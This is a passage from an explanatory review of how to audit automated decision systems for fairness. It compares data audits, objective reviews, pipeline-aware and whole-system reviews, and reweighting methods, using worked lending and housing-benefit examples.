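| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 59.9 days |

Predictive parity improves from each row to the next. The racial gap in jail time almost doubles between the first two rows and then barely changes, while perfect prediction more than doubles the range of jail times. The estimates assume that defendants with the same recorded features received high or low scores as if at random. Abebe and Kasy call that assumption "not credible, but useful for illustration" in their slides. The table shows how far the two kinds of measure can diverge, but it is poor evidence of how Compas affected defendants.

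Their audit guide begins with choices about values. The reviewer decides which outcomes matter, how to measure inequality or welfare, and whether to count only the applicants or the whole population. The reviewer then estimates how treatment changes those outcomes and what would happen under another rule. These estimates require more information than a fairness test does. A lender with a strict threshold never lends to anyone below it, so it has no record of how a loan would have affected them. To find out, it would have to approve some of those applicants at random.

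In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues give another reason to look at consequences. They argue that popular fairness constraints often make things worse for people in marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off.

### Who picks the objective

Kasy and Abebe's second alternative is to ask who chose the quantity that the system maximises, and whose interests the choice serves. They propose a way to estimate the answer from the system's decisions. Suppose a woman in Dockside needs $900 to repair the car she drives to work. She would not be able to repay the loan but would still end up $1,800 better off, even after the damage to her credit record. The lender's refusal is right only if a dollar in her hands is valued at less than 50 cents in the lender's, because she would gain $1,800 and the lender would lose $900. Economists call such a value a welfare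 weight. By working out the weights that would justify a system's decisions, a reviewer can see whose gains count for most. The weights don't reveal what the lender was thinking, since they can be worked out even for a lender that never considered its applicants' gains.

Kasy extended the argument from scoring systems to AI in general in *The Means of Prediction* (2025), a book for general readers. The book defines AI as building automated decision systems that maximise a measurable reward, so somebody has to choose the reward. Kasy argues that in practice this choice belongs to whoever controls the "means of prediction", which are the data, computing infrastructure, expertise and energy that AI requires.

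On this view, most harm from AI comes from conflicts of interest. Kasy's 2024 review describes a hypothetical company that uses a model to promote the employees who will add most to profits. The company passes over two Black employees because the model predicts that one will have children and the other will care for elderly relatives. An economist testifies that the system doesn't discriminate, since it is maximising profit as intended. Better data would not help the two employees, since a more accurate model might identify carers even more reliably.

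That suggests Kasy's argument fits cases where a perfect model would still do the harm. The promotion system is one such case. The face-analysis programs in *Gender Shades* are not, since their makers gained nothing from misclassifying darker-skinned women and had reduced the errors by the time of the follow-up audit. The argument doesn't fit the tumour software either, because doctors and patients both want an accurate outline. Kasy writes that when AI causes harm, the failure to optimise perfectly is usually not the problem. The examples in the book's introduction, which also include health insurers that screen out people likely to become ill, illustrate the conflicts but don't show that they are more common than mistakes.

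Kasy's remedy is democratic control over objectives, in workplaces as well as in national and global politics. Kasy doesn't expect engineers and managers to bring this about, because private companies have to make profits, and looks instead to people with some leverage over those companies, such as unions, journalists, judges and politicians. The book discusses arrangements such as selecting decision makers by lot, but doesn't give a detailed plan. A reviewer can examine an objective before anyone has settled who has the right to choose it.

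### What the reviewer would ask

Ragnedda and Ruiu propose a "power test" of four questions for any audit of a system with serious consequences. The first is "Who defined the problem?" The lender would have to name who chose repayment as the target, list the alternatives they considered and explain what would happen without automation. It would also have to justify every proxy, just as the makers of the health algorithm would have had to justify using cost in place of medical need.

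The reviewer then asks who controls the system. If a city buys its fraud model from a vendor, the contract should let outsiders test it and let the city drop it without losing essential data. The reviewer also asks who benefits and who bears the errors and other burdens, including those that don't appear in the city's accounts. For example, an office can save staff time by making claimants gather more documents and wait longer for appeals. Finally, the reviewer checks whether people can contest a decision, which means correcting their data, reaching a responsible official and getting a remedy in time. Ragnedda and Ruiu also want affected communities to influence the objective before launch. They think existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews could include all of this without a new regulator.

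A reviewer can also question whether the organisation should be predicting anything. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. It raises seven objections, some of which concern data or appeals. The one most relevant to the objective is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college might correctly predict that a student will drop out, but if the student is moving to another city, extra teaching won't help. Decisions can also change the outcome. A higher interest charge can make a borrower less likely to repay, and different repayment options can change the default rate. So the number of good borrowers in Dockside, 30, depends partly on the terms the lender chose.

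People also change their behavior in response to a target. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal to allocate donor kidneys by predicting how long each patient would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a kidney. This would have weakened patients' incentive to look after their kidneys, which was one reason the proposal failed.

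Wang and colleagues searched 387 articles, papers and other documents to see how widely their objections apply. They identified 47 possible examples and studied eight, including Compas, a hiring tool and a loan model. They found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case, but for more than half of the 56 pairings of objection and case, the evidence is partial or circumstantial. They attribute this to secretive developers and a lack of published research. They also drew the objections from past controversies and chose consequential systems to study. Their work shows that the problems recur, but not how often these systems do worse than the officials or rules they replace.

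Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before using it, and they supply 27 questions for developers to answer. If the answers are poor, the organisation can go back to fixed rules, choose by lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or try to make the resource less scarce. A court could help defendants turn up for their hearings instead of jailing those it expects to miss them.

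Their critique is narrower than Kasy and Abebe's. It evaluates developers against their own claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and deliberately leaves out objections to the institution, which the people in charge could dismiss as beyond their control. A lender with a perfect model could answer several of the seven objections, but Kasy and Abebe's objection would still apply.

An objective can change after a reviewer has approved it, especially when developers keep retraining a system on the results of its own decisions. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose a document that records these changes. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some of its actions, and they regard the choice of reward as a political decision. One of the report's six sections, "optimization intent," covers which measures are part of the reward,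 where they came from, which others the developers monitor, and why those are left out of the reward. Another covers whose interests the system affects and how people can challenge it. A changelog lists each revision and the reason for it, so a later reviewer could see, for example, when a lender added late fees to the reward.

Gilbert and colleagues worked through an example with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. The report's questions include whether the designers judge the chatbot by the length of its conversations, which outputs would make them take it offline, and who could veto its public use. Like a datasheet, a Reward Report depends on the honesty of the people who fill it in, but it gives outsiders a written statement of intent to compare with what the system does.

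### Disputed weights

An obvious weakness of welfare analysis is that people disagree about how much each person's gain should count. Suppose a loan would raise a Dockside household's income from $20,000 to $24,000 and a Hillside household's from $60,000 to $64,000. A reviewer who adds up dollars will treat the two gains as equal, while one who adds up square roots of income, a common way to give more weight to the poor, will count the Dockside gain about 1.7 times as heavily. No data can show which reviewer is right, and a lender could fairly complain that the verdict depends on the reviewer's politics.

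Kasy (2019), in *No Data in the Void*, answers that nobody can avoid choosing weights. Leaving a decision to the market weights people in proportion to their disposable income, so a reviewer who takes no position accepts those weights. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks profit is neutral, but it doesn't show that the square root is better.

Reviewers can make the disagreement easier to handle by bringing it into the open, though none of the methods proposed here removes it. Kasy and Abebe suggest reporting a system's effect on every percentile of the population, so that readers can apply their own weights. If one lending rule leaves every percentile better off than another does, anyone who wants people to have more will prefer it, whatever weights they use. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) proposes asking both decision makers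 and the people they judge for their values, then comparing a fairness score with the decision maker's gain. Kasy's 2024 review also allows a compromise that gives some weight to the decision maker's profit, which would address a lender's worry about staying in business.

### Whether any single number will do

Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, deny that any single number can capture the moral question, whether it measures profit or social welfare. "Fairness is not just a number," they write. People hold different values, and some want equal treatment while others want equal results.

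One argument for judging the objective itself concerns choices that depend on several criteria. Suppose a lender compares policies A, B and C. The order from best to worst is A, B, C on cost; B, C, A on the number of people reached; and C, A, B on losses from default. A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. No score can reproduce that pattern, because a score that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. The lender can force an order by weighting the criteria, but then it has to argue about which weights to use.

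Kloumann and Tygert would rather follow the example of courts and doctors. A doctor looks at many test results and decides which matters most for this patient, rather than relying on one health score. Similarly, they want institutions to set prohibitions, respond quickly when something goes wrong and let trusted judges settle conflicts case by case. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes more formally when a single score is not enough. One such case is when two situations get the same score but call for different actions, because one involves a limit that nobody may trade away. Two loan applicants could have the same predicted risk, for instance, when one of the predictions rests on something the law forbids the lender to consider.

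Some of Kloumann and Tygert's evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion. They cite well-known puzzles in which people choose between gambles in ways that no consistent utility function can explain. These puzzles show that people don't maximise a single number, but a bank could still be right to do so. They also concede that one number may be enough for a simple problem, such as steering a robot vacuum cleaner. Training a model in the usual way requires minimising some number. A lender that uses such a model has already chosen that number, so their argument gives a reviewer more reason to examine it.

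Their preference for prohibitions also fits within an objective review, because constraints are part of the objective. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) explains why it matters whether developers write a value as a constraint, which rules some choices out altogether, or as the quantity to maximise, which can crowd out everything else. A car built only for safety, for example, would never leave its parking space. With a constraint, a regulator could forbid employers to mark people down for having relatives to look after, without first deciding how much a carer's income is worth. Prohibitions are less useful in the lending example. The lender refuses people in Dockside because they would not repay, so a rule against refusing them for living there would change nothing. The regulator would still have to decide whether non-repayment is a good enough reason to refuse them.

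## The case for reviewing the whole system instead

In the examples so far, the reader has known where the fault was, but a working reviewer usually starts with only a complaint. In the housing-benefit example, southern applicants who filled in the form correctly were four times as likely to face an investigation, but that figure doesn't show which decision caused the disparity. Some researchers think the reviewer should go through every choice the developers made until the cause turns up. They call this the pipeline-aware approach, after the "pipeline" of steps that leads from a goal to a working system. Others think the reviewer should examine the organisation that uses the model rather than the model itself. Both groups refuse to choose between data and objective, but pipeline reviewers aim to produce a better model, while those who review the organisation may conclude that a better model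 wouldn't help.

### Tracing a disparity to its cause

In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Emily Black and colleagues set out the pipeline approach, which divides development into seven stages: deciding whether a model is worth building, turning the goal into a prediction task, collecting data, preparing the data, training the model, testing it and putting it to use. If the finished model treats groups unequally, the team lists the choices that could plausibly have caused the gap, tries an alternative and measures the gap again.

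Some of the causes they describe could escape both a data audit and an objective review. Whether a team deletes records with blank fields or fills in estimates can by itself noticeably change how a model treats different groups. Translation software can perform worse in languages with long words because of the size of the pieces it cuts text into, and using smaller pieces reduces the gap. Other causes belong to the objective but are easy to overlook. A tax office that predicts how many dollars people misreported will audit different people from one that predicts whether they misreported more than a set amount.

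The usual alternative is to pick a fairness criterion and force the model to meet it. Black and colleagues object that this doesn't address the cause of the unfairness, and they cite evidence that it can widen the gap it is meant to narrow.

A pipeline review starts from a disparity, so its result depends on which disparities someone thought to measure. The lender whose perfect model turned away 70 people in Dockside had equal error rates in both districts, so a team that looked only at error rates would have found no disparity to trace.

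### Where researchers and students look

Black and colleagues screened about 1,000 papers from 2018 to 2022, mostly from eight conferences, to see how much existing research could help a reviewer. About 300 dealt with unfairness arising at a particular stage. Most of that work concerned statistical modelling, where a team picks the type of model and the loss function, and much of it proposed remedies without a way to find the cause. They found little on problem formulation or on whether to build a model at all, and no technique for dealing with the bias that can arise when people work alongside a model.

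Later surveys suggest that the early stages still get little attention. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, classified 95 studies, some of which cover several stages. Only 6 addressed problem definition, compared with 25 on data collection and preparation and 31 on model development. They searched for work on software, so their figures can't show whether the balance has shifted since Black and colleagues' survey. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) reviews a narrower field, in which many devices or organisations train one model without pooling their data, and also finds that researchers have largely overlooked problem formulation.

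Black and colleagues also describe an exercise with 37 graduate students, all of whom had already studied machine learning. The students heard a 45-minute lecture on how choices at each stage can cause harm, then spent half an hour in small teams analysing a type of system they had picked. Many could not explain what would cause the harm. One team, looking at a child-welfare tool that disadvantaged Black communities, blamed the tool's use of only three racial categories. Several teams wrote "biased data" and recommended collecting more data. Members of a team analysing organ transplants disagreed about whether their model was deciding who *should* receive an organ or predicting who *would*.

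The class had only half an hour, and the researchers did not test whether a second class with better tools would do better. Still, the exercise suggests that a list of stages is not enough to lead a reviewer to the cause.

### Fairness as a category error

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan would extend the review to the whole decision-making system, which includes the organisation, the people it judges and the society around them. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that fairness belongs to this system. On his view, asking whether the model alone is fair is a category error, like asking whether a thermometer is healthy.

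Researchers are drawn to the narrow question partly because it gives them a tidy mathematical problem. In 2019, Andrew Selbst and colleagues named this the framing trap, where the frame is the boundary researchers draw around what they study. If the frame includes only the housing-benefit model, they see scores and error rates but not whether an investigation takes a day or delays the rent for three months, or whether the household can appeal.

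Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, which Narayanan cites, shows how much the effects of a risk score can depend on the judges who use it. When the state introduced risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Yet within any one county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both. The difference arose because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban areas. A reviewer could not have discovered this from the model's error rates.

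Narayanan's main example is hiring software. Vendors routinely commission bias audits and advertise the results, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test its software's validity, meaning whether it predicts job performance. Some products score applicants on a video interview or on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. When journalists tested one video tool, Retorio, the same recording scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

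A useless hiring tool can easily pass a bias audit. An employer who tossed a coin for each applicant would select about half the men and half the women, and wrongly reject about half the good applicants of each sex, so an audit of selection or error rates would find no disparity. A tool no more accurate than the coin would pass too, but applicants would still have to perform for a machine that can't judge them. Narayanan adds that employers mostly use these tools for low-paid work in shops and call centres. The usual fairness measures miss that burden on poorer people because each is calculated for a single system. He calls a bias audit "a bandage for a bandage" because he thinks employers buy these tools in response to hiring that was already broken.

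He sorts the harms that fairness work has failed to fix into three clusters by root cause. In one, the disparity is a symptom of an institution that needs reform, such as criminal justice. In another, people cannot get an explanation of a decision or appeal against it. His example is the Netherlands, where officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud. The resulting scandal brought down the cabinet in 2021.

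The remaining cluster consists of political disputes. In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery in certain neighbourhoods, which it said it chose based on cost and efficiency. The share of white residents who could get the service was over double the share of Black residents. No formula can settle how far a retailer should go to make up for a history of segregation, and Narayanan would leave the question to public debate.

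He also gives a reason to doubt that a reviewer can start with the objective. The political scientist Charles Lindblom observed in 1959 that officials usually discover what they value by choosing between actual policies, rather than agreeing on their values first. But a model needs its objective in advance, so somebody has to spell out trade-offs that the officials have never put into words, and the job may fall to the developers. Narayanan suggests that officials may have to settle their goals while they build and test models, when they can see what each version would do to people.

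Narayanan's title claims more than his argument needs. He still holds that unequal error rates are a meaningful warning that the wider system may discriminate, but he objects to requiring the model to achieve equality on such a measure. The narrow question also matters more when no one reviews the model's output before it affects a person. If face-recognition software wrongly locks someone out of an account, most of the harm comes from the software's error.

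### What Dutch practitioners do

Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology reached some of the same conclusions by interviewing 14 data professionals, mainly in the public sector, who build and check these systems. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had commissioned her to find out whether the mathematical methods for measuring and preventing unfairness match the legal test for discrimination. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, Weerts (2026) concludes that the methods overlap with the legal test but can't replace it. All 14 interviewees compared selection rates and, where possible, error rates between groups, but none used the methods that researchers have developed for removing bias from a model. Weerts had sought out people who work on responsible use, so these bias-removal methods are probably at least as rare elsewhere.

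Weerts thinks these practitioners are right to be wary, because the same gap can have several causes. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags more people in one group than in another. The model may have too little useful information about that group, or the records may show more fraud there, in which case a single threshold will tend to produce more false positives. Those records may be accurate, or they may count honest mistakes as fraud. A developer who just requires the model to equalise the errors treats all these situations alike, and the model can even meet that requirement by making more mistakes about the group that had fewer.

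An auditor can't separate these explanations by studying the dataset alone. Someone has to know how the organisation works, and the cause may lie outside the model. Weerts notes that small private landlords often can't supply data as professionally as large housing associations do, so their tenants may face more checks. In other cases, people send in the wrong documents or don't know that they owe a payment. One interviewee suggested giving them better information, which would reduce the disparity without changing the model.

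This part of her report is close to a pipeline review. But Weerts also says that discrimination is not a technical problem and depends on what happens to people after the system selects them and whether they can object in time. The Staatscommissie, a Dutch state commission, is more critical of government, reporting that officials often present data-driven profiling as a technical choice, without any explicit democratic decision about whether it is desirable.

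### Who decides that a review is finished

A review of the whole system has no obvious stopping point. Black and colleagues would repeat their process until the model is "deemed satisfactory", which leaves open who decides and by what standard. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly. With three options at each of seven stages, a team could build 3⁷ = 2,187 different systems. Testing one change at a time would take only 14 trials but could miss changes that work only in combination. Black and colleagues say that researchers have barely studied how the stages interact.

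In their own case study, the consumer lender Upstart agreed in 2020 to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax investigate its lending model, after the NAACP raised concerns about the model's use of applicants' education. The investigators found that the model approved Black and white applicants at different rates. They then built models from different combinations of features and found one that discriminated less but was somewhat less accurate. By the time they finished, however, Upstart had already updated the model they were investigating.

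Black and colleagues blame the investigators' method, a blind search at a single stage, and suggest that better diagnostic tools might have led the investigators to the cause sooner. That is plausible, but most of those tools don't exist yet. Black and colleagues' own contribution, a form called a pipeline card on which developers record their choices at each stage, was still under development when they wrote.

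The institute gives a firmer stopping rule in its summary of Weerts's work, *Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (2026). If an algorithm selects a protected group too often without justification, and nobody can find a solution, the organisation may not use it. Where the statistics are too uncertain to show whether a variable discriminates, the institute advises leaving the variable out. Neither rule limits how long an organisation may spend looking for a repair.

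Responsibility is harder to assign. Several of Weerts's interviewees said that developers should not have to decide whether a system's benefits justify its effects on a group, but that organisations sometimes leave that decision to them. Some had little say over the target variable, and others worked for managers who had not defined the goal clearly. The institute recommends a team with at least a lawyer, a data scientist and an expert in the field concerned. Such a team would have the right knowledge, but it would also need the authority to change a policy or cancel a project.

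Broad reviews can also turn into paperwork. Interviewees told Weerts that a data protection impact assessment, one of several reviews their organisations carry out, can take years. Some found that the official frameworks contained questions with little relevance to their case, so staff treated them as a checklist and skipped discussing whether the system was justified.

### Slow reform and quick repairs

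Reforming an institution may take too long to help the people it is treating badly now, and a repaired model can help them sooner. Microsoft, for example, nearly closed the gap between groups in its face-analysis software in little more than a year. Narayanan concedes that movements to reform particular institutions, such as the criminal justice system, have a mixed record.

Narayanan also lists cases in which fairness work helped. Meta changed how it delivers advertisements, Amazon scrapped the hiring tool that marked down women's CVs, and a British police force altered a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He credits these changes to public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal pressure, and calls them a notable achievement. But he says such cases are few, a judgement based on long experience of the field rather than a systematic count of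 successes and failures. He also admits that it is hard to test many scholars' assumption that small repairs delay deeper reform.

Some institutional changes are small enough to make while a model is in use. An employer could check whether its software predicts job performance, and a city could give people a quick way to correct their records. Narayanan says one reason organisations resist appeals is that they require staff, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. A reviewer who counted those costs might reach a different verdict on the whole project. Narayanan also cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, a welfare agency does more good by spending money to help more people than by spending it to predict more accurately who needs help most. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts raises a similar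 doubt about fraud detection. She believes careful organisations could use such models properly in some cases, but given what they would have to pay for experts and upkeep, preventing the fraud might be more efficient.

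## Whether data and objective can be reviewed separately

A city could hire one reviewer for a model's data and another for its objective, but they would have trouble dividing the work. A developer can often make the same change to the model by editing either the dataset or the training formula. The label column is also hard to assign because it is part of both the data and the objective.

### Copies and weights

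The ordinary training formula counts every recorded case equally. Reweighting gives each case its own weight, *w*:

choose *f* to minimise [*w*₁ × loss(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + *w*ₙ × loss(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)] / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

If every weight is 1, this is the plain average. If a developer copies the first case so that it appears *k* times, the top of the fraction has *k* identical terms, which add up to *k* × loss(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁), and the bottom rises from *n* to *n* + *k* − 1. Giving the original case a weight of *k* has the same effect on both, so the best model is the same.

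Suppose 100 past housing-benefit applications have identical features. Eighty came from the north, and 24 of those contained an overpayment. Twenty came from the south, and 12 of those did. Because the features are identical, the model has to give all the applications the same score. With squared loss, the best score is the share that contained an overpayment, 36/100 = 0.36. If the city's threshold for checking applications is 0.40, it pays applicants with these features without checking them.

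A developer who thinks the south is under-represented might give each southern case a weight of 4. The 20 southern cases then count as 80, with 48 overpayments, and the model predicts (24 + 48)/160 = 0.45. The city might instead collect 60 more southern cases. If overpayments are equally common among them, the prediction is again 0.45. Either way, the city now investigates everyone with these features in both districts.

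An auditor who reviews only the dataset or only the code could miss the change that put a whole class of households under investigation. The dataset has the same 100 rows after the developer adds weights, and the code stays the same when the city adds 60 rows.

Researchers' terms also make data and objective harder to separate. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) class reweighting as "pre-processing", the usual name for repairs to data, although the weights act on the loss. They illustrate a standard way of setting the weights with ten firefighters who sat a promotion exam. Five of the seven white candidates were promoted, and one of the three Hispanic candidates was. If race and promotion were unrelated, 10 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.8 Hispanic candidates would have been promoted, so the one who was gets a weight of 1.8. After weighting, the promotion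 rate is 60 per cent in both groups. The developer hasn't altered any records, but the model trains as if the two groups had been promoted at the same rate.

Some objectives act like a change in the data even though they have no explicit weights. One popular objective, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the highest average loss of any group. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) notes that this is equivalent to preparing for every possible mixture of the groups' data. In the housing example, if the model gives everyone the score *p*, the average loss is 0.21 + (*p* − 0.3)² in the north and 0.24 + (*p* − 0.6)² in the south. Group DRO chooses *p* = 0.5, where the two losses are equal, because moving *p* in either direction would increase one of them. Ordinary training would also give 0.5 if each southern case had a weight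 of 8.

Fairness constraints can also become weights. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) train a model, measure how far it breaks the constraint, raise the penalty for the decisions that break it, and train again. The final system picks at random among the models from these rounds. Suppose the city must flag equal shares of both districts and the model flags too many southerners. A mistake normally carries a penalty of 1, and the next round might add 0.3 for flagging anyone from the south. The penalty is then 1 for missing a southern overpayment and 0.3 for flagging it, so that case gets a weight of 0.7, the difference between the two. A correct southern application gets a weight of 1.3, because flagging it now carries both penalties and leaving it unflagged carries none.

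If the added penalty reaches 1.2, flagging a southern overpayment is penalized more than missing it. The method then relabels the case as a correct payment, with a weight of 0.2. Someone reviewing the objective would see a rule that treats the districts equally, but a data auditor who looked at that round's training cases would find labels that no investigator had recorded.

The match between copies and weights is exact only if the computer finds the best possible model. *Glossary of Common Terms and API Elements*, from the documentation for the widely used programming library scikit-learn, says that whole-number weights work like duplicates. But it adds that some of the library's methods don't yet implement this correctly, and that the match holds only on average when training involves chance.

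Weighting a case and copying it can affect a neural network differently, because the network usually learns from small random batches of cases. A case with a weight of 4 turns up occasionally and moves the model a long way, whereas four copies turn up more often and move it less each time. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (2020) shows that the two methods can lead to different models. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compared discarding, copying and weighting cases on two sets of images. The choice greatly changed accuracy for the worst-served group but barely changed average accuracy. An auditor therefore needs to know both the final proportions of the data and how the developer balanced it.

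### Experiments on balancing and changed objectives

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches on four standard tests. In one, a model classifies photographs of celebrities by whether the person has blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men, so a model that uses gender as a clue can do well on average but badly on blond men. In another test, MultiNLI, a model classifies how two sentences are related. The table gives each model's accuracy, in per cent, on the group where it did worst.

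| Method | MultiNLI | Average of the other three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.6 | 75.5 |
| Discarding cases until groups are equal | 68.9 | 82.2 |
| Drawing cases from small groups more often | 69.6 | 81.3 |
| Group DRO | 78.0 | 81.3 |

Group DRO had the best average across the four tests, but its lead came entirely from MultiNLI. Discarding cases left only 5,548 of the hair photographs, yet accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 79.7 to 85.6 per cent. Having records of group membership mattered more than the choice between balancing and group DRO. When the researchers picked the final version of each model without using those records, the scores of these four methods fell by 10 to 17 points.

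Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, argue that the right repair depends on what causes the unwanted pattern. They trained models to classify handwritten digits as smaller or larger than 5, after adding coloured noise that usually matched the answer. Balancing the data so that colour no longer matched the answer raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 38 to 84 per cent. But when the colour depended on the digit and another factor together, a model trained on balanced data got one group wrong every time. By their analysis, adding a penalty to the objective would work in that case. They also prove that balancing the data first can stop a penalty from working when it would have worked alone. If two reviewers each approved one of these repairs separately, the combination could therefore be worse than the penalty alone.

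Sometimes the balance of the data hardly matters. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied one group's share of the training data from 0 to 100 per cent in ten-point steps. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not this stage of training had included any older patients. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none from that source. The researchers' explanation is that a group's share matters more when the model already represents that group differently from the others.

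Comparisons from 2026 don't show a consistent winner either. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), using artificial records designed to protect privacy, found that changing the objective reduced bias less than repairing the data or the finished model's decisions, but preserved more accuracy. In *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026), objectives with a fairness penalty offered better compromises than the paper's own method of repairing data. The paper argues that data repair is still useful because an organisation can repair data before sharing it, without relying on the skill or goodwill of whoever trains the model.

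Saini and colleagues combined the approaches by searching for the weights that best served a chosen objective. Their program started with 20 random sets of weights, trained a model with each, and then recombined and altered the better sets over 50 rounds. They compared the results with equal weights and with the standard method from the firefighter example, scoring each by the range and quality of the compromises it offered between accuracy and fairness. When fairness meant equal acceptance rates, the evolved weights beat both alternatives on 10 of 11 datasets. When it meant similar rates of wrongly rejecting people, they did so on only 2. (The comparison probably flatters the evolved weights, because the equal-weight models differed only in their random starting points and so covered a narrower range.)

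They offer a possible reason in a toy example with two people in group A and four in group B. The model first accepts nobody from A and three people from B. After reweighting, it still accepts nobody from A and accepts only one person from B. Accuracy stays at four out of six, and the fairness score improves because the gap in acceptance rates falls from 75 percentage points to 25. But nobody is better off, and one of the two people who lost their place was qualified. A data auditor who finds a column of weights in a dataset therefore has to ask what the developer meant the weights to achieve, which is a question about the objective.

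### What weights can't supply

In the housing example, weighting moved the score from 0.36 to 0.45 but didn't help the model tell the districts apart. The recorded overpayment rate was 30 per cent in the north and 60 per cent in the south, so 0.45 is wrong for both. To do better, the model needs a feature that explains the difference, such as how much a household's income varies from month to month.

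Weights don't add evidence either. With 12 overpayments in 20 southern cases, the true southern rate could plausibly lie between 39 and 81 per cent. Adding 60 new cases with the same rate would narrow that range to between 49 and 71 per cent, whereas a weight of 4 only makes the original 20 count as 80. If those 20 happened to be unusual, weighting would increase the resulting error's influence on the model.

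Weights also cannot supply outcomes that nobody observed. This is known as the problem of selective labels, and it affects both the city and lenders. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) also gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant commits an offence before trial only if it releases them. Tests that use only the observed cases can be badly wrong about the others. If the city receives 100 applications, checks 25 and finds 10 overpayments, the total could be anywhere from 10 to 85, because the other 75 were not checked.

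Weighting can fill this gap if the recorded features account for how investigators chose their cases and every kind of applicant had some chance of being checked. If investigators checked half of the applicants with irregular incomes and a tenth of the rest, weights of 2 and 10 restore the right proportions. But if they never checked pensioners, the data will contain no pensioners to weight. And if they followed unrecorded hunches, the weighted data will still reflect those hunches.

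Liu and colleagues show that a reviewer can sometimes reach a conclusion without either condition. When accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means equal selection rates, they can test whether any set of missing outcomes would make the current system one of the best compromises between the two. If none would, they construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Their October 2026 draft does not yet include an application to real data.

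Selective labels can be hard to notice because a model may predict the available labels very well. One of the 15 data scientists interviewed for Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues' *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) described a model meant to find people at risk of coeliac disease among all the patients at a general clinic. It predicted test results accurately, but the data scientist then realised that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, so the results gave little information about the others. The team considered several workarounds, found none feasible, and dropped the project.

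Reweighting training examples doesn't generally change what a label measures. If a health model predicts patients' costs, reweighting the patients changes whose costs it fits most closely, but the model still predicts costs rather than illness.

### The label column

Whether a label is accurate depends on what it is meant to measure. The entry "arrested" may be a perfect record of an arrest but a poor record of a crime. An auditor who thinks the target is arrests will approve the column, while one who thinks it is crime will reject it. Passi and Barocas make the related point that choosing a target often means choosing between more and less accurate labels.

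Reviewers can ask whether correcting individual entries would solve the problem. Corrections would fix honest mistakes recorded as overpayments, so that fault is in the data. They wouldn't address the underpayments that the city never looks for, because that fault is in the objective.

That test fails when there is no true value to check an entry against. Another data scientist told Guerdan and colleagues about trying to measure the "academic work ethic" of new university students, which nobody had recorded. The solution was to predict students' grades from their admission test scores and treat lower grades than predicted as a sign of poor work ethic. This had some support, since students who scored low on the measure were more willing to copy homework. But a student who was ill or had a part-time job could also get lower grades than predicted. The label exists only because of the definition,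 so an auditor can't check its accuracy without asking whether the definition is fair.

### When the available data picks the target

Passi and Barocas saw a data science team change its objective because it lacked data. One of them worked as a data scientist at the team's American company for six months in 2017 as fieldwork. A subsidiary they call CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and it wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The team defined a good lead as someone whom a particular dealer would finance, and planned to match people with dealers. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved.

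The team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of its leads. According to market research, people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team made the target whether a score was above 500. The analysts could now sort people into two classes, but they never got a usable model. Many scores came as ranges that included the threshold, such as 476 to 525. The models did little better than chance on these cases, and the company halted the project.

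The change of target could have greatly affected borrowers. Someone with a credit score of 480 might have reached a dealer who had financed similar people before under the matching plan, but CarCorp might never have passed that person's details to anyone under the credit-score plan. Matching would also have repeated any bias in the dealers' past decisions, so Passi and Barocas don't conclude that it was fairer. The team didn't explicitly debate the ethics of either version.

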